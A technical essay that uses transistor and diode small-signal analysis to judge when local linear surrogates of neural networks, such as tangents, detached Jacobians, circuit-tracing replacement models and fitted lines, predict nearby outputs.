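An amplifier's designer decides how large the signal may be, and can add an emitter resistor if the signal is too large for the transistor. An interpretability researcher usually can't choose how large a change to consider, because the work begins with a question about two particular inputs, such as how the answer would change if the prompt mentioned Italy instead of Spain.

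Text makes this harder because tokens can't change gradually. The model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so replacing a token makes the input jump from one embedding to another. A derivative is defined as a limit over ever smaller changes to the input, and replacing tokens can't produce such changes.

One option is to call a change small if it swaps a token for one with a similar embedding. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures sensitivity by comparing the model's outputs before and after such swaps, which requires no derivative. Some tokens have very close neighbours. For example, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the same word with and without a leading space often has similar embeddings. It also reports that only a small fraction of swaps have a negligible effect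 on the output. This is expected, since otherwise the output would depend little on most of the text.

A researcher can also move only part of the way from one activation to another. Most of the points in between are not produced by any text, but the researcher can insert them into the model. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. They recorded the residual stream at that position after the first layer, moved from one prompt's vector to the other's in small equal steps, and measured how much the final layer's output changed.

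The output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, changed roughly in proportion to the step when the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed except for a jump partway along. A tangent at the start of this second path would predict almost no effect, yet the full replacement changes the most likely next word from "quiet" to "a". Similarly, the slope of a transistor in cutoff is almost zero until the base voltage rises far enough. Designers avoid biasing an amplifier in that region, but researchers have to work with whatever activation the prompt produces.

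Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Training therefore seems to create much of this nonlinearity. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The safe size of a perturbation also depends on its direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and records the smallest angle at which the later response exceeds a threshold. This angle differs between directions, so a single radius around an activation must be small enough for the most sensitive one. Similarly, a few millivolts matter at a transistor's base but not at its collector, though a circuit designer, unlike someone analysing a network,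 knows in advance which input is more sensitive.

Some real replacements are small enough for a linear estimate to be accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), for example, found that first-order estimates of activation patching had a median error of only 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. But this accuracy had to be measured, whereas the amplifier's designer set the signal size in advance.

### Holding the operating point

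In a circuit, the power supply and bias resistors set the operating point, and the signal is a separate, smaller quantity added to it, so one set of slopes works for every signal small enough for the linear approximation to hold. In a network, the prompt sets the operating point and is also the input that varies, so each new prompt needs new slopes. The constants that a layer adds are also called "biases", but they don't hold the activations at any particular value. Normalisation comes closer to fixing an operating point because it keeps a vector's length nearly constant, though the vector can still point in any direction.

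The bookkeeping that separates steady values from signals does carry over. Take a layer with weights W, a constant b and an input h. Changing the input by δ changes the result (before the activation function) by

W(h + δ) + b − (Wh + b) = Wδ

A constant term, such as a layer's bias, drops out of the equation for changes, just as a constant voltage source becomes a plain wire in a small-signal circuit. Dropping it is exact for changes of any size, and so is adding each block's update to the residual stream. As in a circuit, all the approximation comes from the nonlinear parts.

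The residual stream adds each block's update exactly, but the model as a whole is still nonlinear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives the example of adding a vector to the stream at some layer. The vector passes forward, but every later block now reads a different stream, so the final stream is still a sum, but of different updates. According to the same note, a network without a residual stream can also be written as a trivial sum, so the sum can't be what makes a linear method work, and such methods should be judged by their results.

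### The number of variables

A transistor's collector current depends mainly on one voltage, so an engineer can draw the curve, see where it bends, and check the signal at each transistor in turn. Each nonlinear unit in a neural network is just as simple, but there are far more of them. OLMo-7B, one of the models Janiak and colleagues tested, has 32 layers of 11,008 units, or about 352,000 for every token position, not counting the nonlinearities in attention and normalisation.

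Curvature also becomes harder to tabulate. A single output of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 slopes with respect to one position's residual stream, but the corresponding Hessian has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

Small changes to many variables can also add up to a large one. A change of 0.01 in one of 4,096 numbers has a length of 0.01, while a change of 0.01 in all of them has a length of 0.64. The error bound is proportional to the square of the length, so it is 4,096 times larger in the second case. The actual error may be much smaller, because the curvature can be weak in that direction or the contributions of different variables can cancel, but the bound must hold even when neither happens.

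### Networks made of straight pieces

In a ReLU network, all of the tangent's error comes from crossing the borders between linear pieces. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 1, only the first term is active, so f rises with a slope of 1. Above 1, the second term adds a slope of −2, so f falls with a slope of −1. At x = 0.9, the value is 0.9 and the slope is 1. The tangent there gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 at x = 1.5, but the true value is 1.5 − 2·0.5 = 0.5.

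Taylor's bound doesn't apply here because f has no second derivative at x = 1. The second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so setting M = 0 in the bound would give a maximum error of zero, but the actual error is 1.

Smoothing the corner makes the theorem apply again but doesn't make it much more useful. If the smooth curve ln(1 + e^(100x))/100 replaces each ReLU, the network's second derivative is only about −0.009 at x = 0.9 but reaches −50 at x = 1. The tangent's error at 1.5 is still about 1. An estimate based only on the curvature at 0.9 would be about 0.002, and the bound based on the largest curvature between 0.9 and 1.5 would be 9. Networks with GELU can have the same problem wherever large weights make a gradual bend sharp.

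For a ReLU network, the right quantity is the distance to the nearest border. Within one piece, each neuron's input z is a linear function of the network's input, so a program can work out exactly where z would reach zero. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance as

distance = smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all neurons

In the example, the two neurons have z = 0.9 and z = −0.1, and each z has a slope of 1 in x, so the nearest border is 0.1 away. The tangent is exact for any change in x smaller than that. Past the border at x = 1, the error is 2·(x − 1), where 2 is the change in slope and x − 1 is the distance past the border.

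Circuits of ideal diodes and resistors are also piecewise linear. An ideal diode acts as a wire when current flows forwards and as a gap when the voltage is reversed. If a source of voltage v drives a resistor through one such diode, the voltage across the resistor is ReLU(v). To solve a larger circuit, an engineer guesses which diodes conduct, solves the resulting linear circuit, and checks that every conducting diode carries forward current and every other diode has a reverse voltage. The linear solution stays exact as the source voltages change, until a diode switches. The diodes' states correspond to the signs of the pre-activations in a ReLU network, and the engineer's check is the same as testing whether an input is still in the same linear piece.

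The pieces are very small. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Throughout training, the average distance to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. With 192 neurons, this is about 0.002 to 0.008.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) measured how far each of the 10,000 MNIST test images was from the nearest boundary of its linear piece, in a network with 98% accuracy. The median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image 0.11, about 180 times the median distance. Every test image lay in a different linear piece, so no two images shared an exact local surrogate.

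Training can enlarge a network's linear pieces. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for borders close to the training images, and the median distance to a border rose to 0.0092 with the same accuracy, or 0.0297 with accuracy one percentage point lower. This is the closest parallel in a network to emitter degeneration, since in both cases the builder changes the device so that its linear model holds over a wider range. The gain was much smaller in an 18-layer image network. Its roughly 270,000 inputs made the exact distance impractical to compute, so Lee and colleagues sampled nearby images and measured how much the gradient changed on average. The median of these averages fell by only 6%.

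*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) likewise finds that the pieces of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees. But leaving a piece doesn't necessarily cause a large error. If one neuron out of thousands switches on, the slopes may barely change. Engineers have long made smooth curves with circuits in which each diode adds a slight bend. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between two dissimilar prompts, but the output made only one visible jump. The distance to the nearest border is therefore a safe minimum for the validity region, but the region for a tolerance of, say, 5% may be much larger, and researchers have to find it another way. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the average density of borders around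 a dataset, which indicates how often the slopes change, though not by how much.

### Recurrent networks at rest

The concept of an operating point applies much better to a recurrent network. At each step, the network applies the same function F to its internal state h and a new input x. If the input stays constant, there may be a fixed point h*, a state that F maps to itself. The constant input then acts like the circuit's power supply, and a network at h* stays there until something disturbs it.

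David Sussillo and Omri Barak made this into a standard method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes it, the researcher searches for states that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

which is zero exactly at a fixed point, and then computes the Jacobian J of F there. A small disturbance δ becomes approximately Jδ after one step, J²δ after two, and so on. The method has helped to explain how trained networks store bits, generate sine waves and make decisions that depend on context. Networks trained on the same task can have very different weights and still share the same arrangement of fixed points.

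Circuit engineers check whether a small disturbance dies out, and J can be used to check the same thing here. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies changes in certain directions (complex eigenvalues describe changes that also rotate). If F is smooth near h* and every eigenvalue is smaller than one in size, all sufficiently small disturbances die out. If any eigenvalue is larger than one in size, some disturbances grow, however small they are at the start. If the largest size is exactly one, the tangent alone doesn't determine whether disturbances die out. For example, the rules h → h − h³ and h → h + h³ both have a slope of 1 at zero, but the first moves small values toward zero and the second moves them away.

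So for this question a local linear surrogate of a neural network is justified for the same reasons as in a circuit, but its answer applies only near the point of linearization. Suppose a state η changes at the rate η − η³. The slope of this rate at zero is 1, so the linear model predicts that a small positive η will grow exponentially forever. It actually settles at 1, and a small negative η settles at −1. The linear model correctly identifies zero as unstable, but it can't predict where the state will end up.

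Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find this pattern in a well-known 100-unit network that bases a decision on one of two signals, depending on context. They find that when a signal is present, the network has two stable fixed points, one for each decision, with an unstable one between them. The decision depends on which side of the boundary between the two stable points the state starts on, and the signal moves that boundary. The usual explanation is instead that the state moves along a line of "slow points", where it hardly changes. No single linear model can contain two separate stable states, so Marraffa and colleagues fit a fifth-degree polynomial along a curve through the fixed points, which predicts the network's path with an error of about 3%.

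They also object to any linearisation at slow points, though the practice is common. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), for example, keeps the 100 slowest points out of about 1,000 and computes the largest eigenvalue at each. At a slow point the state is still drifting. Suppose it drifts by 0.001 per step, while an eigenvalue of 1.01 makes a disturbance of 0.01 grow by 0.0001. The drift is then ten times larger than the growth. J still indicates how two nearby states separate over the next few steps, but both may soon leave the region where J applies.

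Even a true fixed point may have little to do with the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks with a penalty for resembling an earlier solution. The new networks had unstable fixed points, but they held the memory required by the task through oscillating activity rather than by using those points directly. A researcher who analysed only the fixed points would have missed this mechanism, even with correct linear models.

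The method fits text even less well, because a new word arrives at every step. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies it to recurrent networks that classify short requests. The paper finds fixed points with the input held at zero, linearises around them, and then separately examines how real words move the state. The method fits transformers worse still. A standard transformer passes its input once through a sequence of different blocks, so no state has time to settle, and the eigenvalues of a block's Jacobian don't establish stability.

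### Control theory for feedforward networks

Moon's importance scores describe a feedforward network at one operating point, but they come from the control theory of systems that change over time. That theory uses numbers called Hankel singular values to rank the internal patterns that carry a signal from input to output.

Moon has to remove time from the theory, because a feedforward network has no state that persists from one step to the next. The Hankel singular values are then the singular values of the Jacobian from input to output. Moon's first example has one input, one output and four hidden neurons. Its only nonzero Hankel singular value is 0.288, which is the slope of the output at the chosen input. So the method adds a way to divide the slope among the neurons, but no new evidence that the slope is a good guide to the network.

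Moon tested only this network and the six-neuron one, and did not compare the linear predictions with the true outputs. The first network's printed weights allow that comparison. At the operating point, x = 0.5, its output is 0.144.

| Change in the input | Change predicted by the tangent | True change | Size of the tangent's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.029 | +0.030 | 5% too small |
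| +1 | +0.288 | +0.481 | 40% too small |
| −1 | −0.288 | −0.175 | 64% too large |

These errors are about as large as those of a bipolar transistor at 2.5 mV and 25 mV. An engineer can predict the transistor's errors from the thermal voltage without running the circuit. For Moon's network, the simplest way to find the errors is to run the network at the new inputs, which gives the true outputs and makes the linear prediction unnecessary. This takes almost no compute for a network with one input, but a language model has far too many possible changes to try them all.

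## Does a linear map that reproduces one output exactly predict nearby outputs?

A diode that carries 1 mA at 0.65 V has a static resistance of 650 ohms, which is the total voltage divided by the total current. Its small-signal resistance, a small change in voltage divided by the resulting change in current, is V_T/I, or 25 ohms. On a graph of current against voltage, the static resistance corresponds to a straight line from the origin through the operating point, and the small-signal resistance corresponds to the tangent at that point.

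| Change in voltage | Change predicted by the static line | Change predicted by the tangent | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 mV | +0.0015 mA | +0.040 mA | +0.041 mA |
| +5 mV | +0.0077 mA | +0.200 mA | +0.221 mA |
| −5 mV | −0.0077 mA | −0.200 mA | −0.181 mA |
| −650 mV | −1 mA | −26 mA | −1 mA |

The static line gives exactly the right current at 0.65 V, but it underestimates the effect of a small voltage change on the current by a factor of about 26. The static line is also exact at zero volts, where the diode carries no current but the tangent predicts a reverse current of 25 mA.

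Engineers use the static resistance to calculate the heat the diode produces, V²/R, which is 0.65 mW. Using the small-signal resistance of 25 ohms in that formula would wrongly give 17 mW. But only the small-signal resistance correctly predicts how the diode responds to a small signal.

Researchers have built both kinds of linear map for language models. A static map can match a model's output almost to the last digit and still mispredict how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

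### Freezing a model's coefficients

The static line treats the current as i = G·v and holds the conductance G constant, although the real G depends on v. The same can be done with many inputs if the function has the form

f(x) = A(x)·x

where A(x) is a matrix whose entries depend on the input. Holding A at its value for one input x* gives a frozen-coefficient map. It reproduces the output at x* because A(x*)·x* is f(x*) by definition.

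Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, does this for whole transformers. Each nonlinear operation in these models is a product, and Golden freezes one factor and lets the other vary:

- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden freezes the size.
- The Swish activation function multiplies a number by its sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from zero to one. Golden freezes the sigmoid. Llama 3 models multiply a Swish by a second linear function of the input, and there Golden freezes the whole Swish.
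- Attention multiplies vectors from several positions by attention weights. Golden freezes the weights.

PyTorch, a common neural network library, has a "detach" operation that treats a value as a constant when computing derivatives. Detaching the frozen factors leaves the model's output unchanged, but PyTorch then differentiates a simpler function that is linear in the input. Golden calls the resulting derivative the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix for each input token, and multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output vector. This only works if the model's layers add no constants, which is true of many open models.

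For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstructed output of Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, had a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Golden shows similar matches for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, and an earlier version of the work included a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. In that earlier version, Golden reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as precision increases, as rounding error would.

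So the match confirms that the program froze the right factors, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves linearly. Exact reproduction at one input is easy to achieve. For any function f and any nonzero input x*, the matrix

f(x*)·x*ᵀ / ‖x*‖²

turns x* into f(x*) exactly, and computing it requires no knowledge of how f works. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they contain the attention weights and other factors that the model actually used. They show how the output vector adds up from the input vectors once those factors are fixed.

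Even that breakdown depends on which factor is frozen. For example, if the output is the product of two inputs with values 2 and 3, freezing the first input gives the map "2 times the second input", which attributes the whole output of 6 to the second input. Freezing the second gives "3 times the first input", which attributes all of it to the first. The activation in Llama 3 is also a product, so one could freeze its other factors instead and reproduce the same output with different matrices.

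Golden uses the matrices to study what the model computes. In Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest output directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions correspond to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". The matrices are close to low rank. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is 1 when a matrix responds to only one input direction. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But the stable rank describes the matrix with its factors frozen, and an input can also affect the output by changing those factors, possibly along many other directions.

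### The part of the slope that freezing removes

The product rule from calculus shows how a frozen-coefficient map differs from the Jacobian. For a small change δ in the input,

J(x*)·δ = A(x*)·δ + (the change in A caused by δ)·x*

The frozen map keeps the first term and drops the second. For the diode, the first term is 1/650 and the full slope is 1/25, so the dropped term accounts for about 96% of the slope.

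Without the dropped term, the frozen map can predict a change in the wrong direction. At an input of −2, the sigmoid factor in Swish is 0.119, so the frozen map predicts that raising the input by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.012. The output actually falls by 0.009, because the sigmoid factor grows as the input rises and here it multiplies a negative number.

For normalisation, the error depends on the direction of the change. Suppose the operation divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Making the input 10% longer does not change the output, but the frozen map predicts that the output grows by 10%. A small change at right angles to the vector hardly affects its length, so the frozen map is accurate for that change.

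With attention, the frozen map drops the term for the shift in the attention weights, and that shift can make attention's slope very steep.

ReLU is an exception because its factor is zero or one and changes only when the input crosses zero. In a ReLU network without added constants, the second term is therefore zero inside each linear piece, and the frozen map and the Jacobian are the same matrix. Golden's method extends earlier work on image-denoising networks of this kind. With an added constant, the Jacobian times the input no longer gives the output. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has an output of 2 and a slope of 1 at x = 3, but the slope times the input is 3.

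Golden also multiplies the ordinary Jacobian by the input and finds that the result is nowhere near the model's output. The same thing happens with the diode, where 0.65 V divided by 25 ohms is 26 mA instead of 1 mA. This doesn't count against the Jacobian as a local surrogate, because a tangent needs a constant term:

f(x) ≈ f(x*) + J(x*)·(x − x*)

With that term, the tangent also reproduces the output at x* exactly, and it has the right slope there. For any small enough change on which the two maps disagree, the tangent gives the better prediction. Attribution patching and the Jacobian lens, two other linear methods for language models, start from ordinary derivatives.

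Golden says that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at its operating point and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. The earlier version of the paper described language models as "locally linear", while the later one uses "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate because the match holds at a single point. Golden also argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models, since there is no obvious need to explore the space between the embeddings of real tokens. But a prompt with a different word is another real input, and the frozen factors change for that input too.

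One of Golden's experiments does apply a detached Jacobian to other prompts. Golden computed the matrices at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge". Golden then multiplied a new prompt's embeddings by these matrices and mixed the result into the model's activations at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B normally continued "I'm going to arizona to see the" with the Grand Canyon. With the result mixed in, it wrote about hiking the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.

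Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic content. The experiment supports that, although it is a pilot with one example for each of three models. It does not support using the matrices for prediction, because they shifted the output for the new prompt towards the old prompt's answer, whereas a good predictor would have given the new prompt's own answer.

### A replacement model built for one prompt

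The local replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* also matches the original model exactly on one prompt, but keeps some of the nonlinearity. Anthropic researchers built it in four steps for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

**1. Replace the MLPs with features.** An MLP is the part of a transformer block that contains the activation function. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of all the MLPs. It consists of millions of units called features. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer, and is active only if this sum exceeds a threshold. An active feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the predicted MLP outputs at its own layer and later ones. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises activating many features at once. The largest transcoder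 for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

**2. The researchers add the errors back.** The features predict the MLP outputs imperfectly, with an average error of about 11.5% for that transcoder and 21.7% for the largest one for Haiku. When the features replaced the MLPs without correction, these errors built up from layer to layer, and the 18-layer model and its replacement agreed on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore run the original model on the prompt they want to study, record the error at each layer and position, and add it to the replacement model as a constant. This preserves the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* explains.

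3. The attention weights and normalisation denominators stay fixed at their values for this prompt, as in Golden's method. The only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds.

**4. Calculate the connections.** The effect of one feature on another's input is now linear, so the researchers can write it as

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is a derivative taken with the MLP outputs, attention weights and denominators held constant. A feature's total input is the sum of all the contributions to it, including those from the input embeddings and the error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as a network of arrows called an attribution graph, then remove the less important parts.

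The replacement model now has exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. *Circuit Tracing* describes this as "similar in spirit to a Taylor approximation", because the two models agree at one point and diverge as the input moves away from it.

The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches a function's value and slope, while the error terms in step 2 only guarantee a match in value. Suppose part of a model computes x² and the features compute 1.5x instead. At x = 2, the true value is 4 and the features give 3, so an error term of 1 makes the total correct. If x rises to 2.1, the true value rises by 0.41 but the replacement rises by only 0.15. The error term can't correct this because it is a constant.

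The features could still have roughly the right slopes, because they were trained on many inputs and a function that approximates another over a wide range often has similar slopes. But neither the training nor the error terms guarantee this. Freezing attention and normalisation also removes part of the slope, as it does in Golden's method. So experiments are needed to determine whether the replacement model predicts nearby outputs.

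### What happens when both models receive the same change

To find out, the researchers changed the activations at one token position in both models and compared the effects at later layers. They either altered an earlier feature, added a random vector, or added the vector that a feature responds to most strongly.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised mean squared error was about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means the effects point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the error is measured relative to the squared size of the true effect, 0.4 means the typical error is about 63% as large as the effect itself (the square root of 0.4). By that measure, the error for a single pair of effects with a cosine similarity of 0.8 is at least 0.36, whatever their relative sizes. Most of the error at this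 stage therefore seems to come from the difference in direction.

At −25 mV, five times the usual small-signal limit, a transistor's tangent approximation has an error of 58%. This percentage error approaches zero as the signal shrinks, but the replacement model's may not. Repeating the test with ever smaller changes would show how much of the replacement model's error comes from wrong slopes, because that part of the percentage error would remain.

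The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, while its size could become very inaccurate. *Circuit Tracing* suggests that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size. In the original model, normalisation limits how much a larger vector can affect the next layer, and freezing the denominator removes that limit.

Larger transcoders reproduced the original MLP outputs more accurately, but when predicting the effects of changes, they were slightly worse on direction and made larger errors in size. This is direct evidence that a surrogate can match a model's outputs more closely without better predicting how the model responds to changes.

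The researchers also held attention constant in the original model during these tests, so the figures leave out any error from freezing attention. The replacement model's task would be harder if attention could change.

### Rankings and chains of effects

The attribution graphs did better at the easier task of ranking features by their influence on each other. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists, so it could be perfect even if every predicted effect were ten times too large. The researchers also ignored whether each effect was positive or negative. The result supports using a graph to choose which features to investigate,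 but not to calculate how much they matter.

Some of the agreement also comes from the experiment's design. *Circuit Tracing* notes that direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, because the experiment adds the same vectors that the researchers used to calculate the graph. Indirect effects are a stronger test. If the graph shows that feature A activates B, and B activates C, then suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but C may not fall as the graph predicts.

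The chains often had the predicted effect, though the details were sometimes wrong. In one experiment, Haiku calculated 36 + 59. The graph contained one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. *Circuit Tracing* warns against reading too much into the exact digits.

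The researchers also often had to make features negative to change an answer, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

A graph can also be misleading about prompts other than the one it was built for. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model should complete this with a year after 1711, and earlier research had found individual neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt. The graph's most influential feature for one of the answers favoured two-digit years above about 12, which looks like the rule "later than the starting year". But when Goodfire changed the starting year, the years this feature favoured didn't shift to match. It still favoured 62 when the war had started in 1790.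 Another feature was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Both features help to explain the answer for 1711, but neither computes "later than the starting year" in general.

### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention can remove the most important part of an explanation, which is a more basic problem than inaccurate numbers. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that information from the earlier "Sally" leads to this prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

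Earlier research on small transformers explained this behaviour. Some parts of the model's attention, called induction heads, look for earlier copies of the current word and attend to the word that followed. The current word is "Aunt", so they attend to "Sally". If the first "Aunt" were "Cousin", this match would disappear, but a model with frozen attention would keep attending to "Sally" and so miss the main effect of the change.

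The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly answers B. The main path in the graph starts from a feature that is active on text following "(b)", which explains how the model produces the letter but not how it identifies 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The graph had left out their effect because it passes through attention. If someone swapped the years in options A and B, the frozen attention would still point to B, even though A would be correct.

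A word that seems unimportant may also matter by affecting attention. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect its main role was to direct attention.

Similarly, a small-signal circuit doesn't show how its bias was set. The transconductance in the running example would be the same whether a resistor or a current source set the steady current. This omission causes little trouble in an amplifier, but it matters more in a transformer, because the words whose effects the researcher wants to trace also determine the attention weights.

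Freezing attention is therefore closer to replacing the transistor with its static resistance. The transistor in the running example carries 1 mA with 10 V between its collector and emitter, so a 10 kΩ resistor between those terminals could replace it without changing the steady collector voltage or current. But the base voltage would no longer affect the current, so the gain would be zero instead of −400. The small-signal model avoids this by including that effect. An equivalent model of attention would have to include the input's effect on the attention weights.

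### Tracing the causes of attention

Including that effect is difficult because each attention score depends on two positions. The model computes the score by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from a position it might attend to, the key. *Circuit Tracing* notes that a researcher could divide each score among pairs of features, one from each position, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

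Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, approach the problem through the matrix that each attention head uses to compare queries with keys. (An attention head is one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel in the same layer.) Leaving aside details that vary between models, the score that position d gives to position s is

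score = x_dᵀ · Ω · x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is the head's fixed matrix. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions. Each pair acts as a separate channel through which earlier parts of the model can affect the score.

For each channel, Franco and colleagues calculate how much every earlier component contributes to it. They rank these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them one at a time, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed contributions as the causes of the head's attention, then repeat the procedure for the heads that produced those contributions, working backwards through the model.

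According to Franco and colleagues, an earlier version of the method used a linear surrogate for attention, which led it to include components that weren't real causes. Attention weights depend on the differences between scores, so a component that raises every score equally has no effect on them. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores of 5 and 3. The first receives a weight of 0.88. If one component contributed 3 to each score, removing it would leave scores of 2 and 0, and the weight would still be 0.88. An analysis of the first score alone would attribute more than half of that score to the component. The new method avoids this error by recalculating the actual weight after each removal.

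The new version produces much smaller graphs. Franco and colleagues tested both versions on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. The average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. Dropping the linear surrogate doesn't account for all of this reduction, because the new version also identifies the contributions more precisely.

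The connections are not always easy to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each one and tested whether the description fitted better with the contexts where the connection was strongest than with random contexts. It did for 63% of the connections in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

A trace of this kind keeps the nonlinear calculation of the attention weights, so for the "Aunt Sally" prompt it could in principle lead from the attention on "Sally" back to the earlier "Aunt", the step missing from the attribution graph. However, it gives a list of causes for one prompt, not a linear map that predicts the output for another.

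## How does a line fitted to samples differ from a tangent?

Tangents and frozen-coefficient maps both come from a model's state at a single input. Another way to build a local linear surrogate is to run the model on many nearby inputs and fit a straight line to the outputs. LIME, a widely used method for explaining individual predictions, does this without needing access to the model's weights. Engineers do the same with circuits when a signal is too large for the tangent to be accurate. The fitted line can have a very different slope from the tangent, even when both are computed correctly.

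### The gain of a clipping amplifier

Suppose an amplifier's output equals its input between −1 and 1 volt and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. The tangent at zero has a slope of 1, which is exactly right within that range but too steep for a signal that often goes beyond it.

To find a better slope, the engineer has to state which inputs the amplifier will receive. A common choice is a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, which sets the typical size of the signal. The engineer then picks the line with the smallest mean squared error over that distribution. Its slope is the equivalent gain:

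equivalent gain = cov(x, y) / var(x)

Here x is the input and y is the output. The variance, var(x), is the average squared deviation of x from its mean, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is the average product of the deviations of x and y from their means. The errors in the table are root-mean-square values in volts.

| σ of the input | Slope of the tangent at zero | Equivalent gain | Error of the tangent | Error of the fitted line |
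|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 V | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 V | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 2 V | 1 | 0.38 | 1.30 | 0.39 |

At σ = 2, the tangent's typical error is larger than any output the amplifier can produce. But the fitted line is worse for small signals. For an input of 0.1 V, the amplifier outputs 0.1 V, while the line fitted at σ = 2 predicts 0.038 V.

The describing function, an older version of this method, applies to sine waves. In *Nonlinear control systems with random inputs*, Booton (1954) interpreted it as a mean-square fit and extended it to random signals. The equivalent gain depends on the shape of the signal's distribution as well as its spread. The clipping amplifier's equivalent gain is 0.61 for a sine wave with a peak of 2 V, but 0.52 for a Gaussian signal of the same power.

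The error left by a fitted line is determined entirely by the input, rather than being random noise. According to Bussgang's theorem, from *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals* (Bussgang, 1952), passing one of two Gaussian signals through a nonlinear device only multiplies their correlation by a constant. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) explains that this constant is the equivalent gain, and that the output is the gain times the input plus a distortion uncorrelated with the input. At σ = 1, the distortion is always +0.16 V when the input is 0.5 V and −1.05 V when the input is 3 V, even though the positive and negative errors balance over the distribution.

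### An operating point in the flat part

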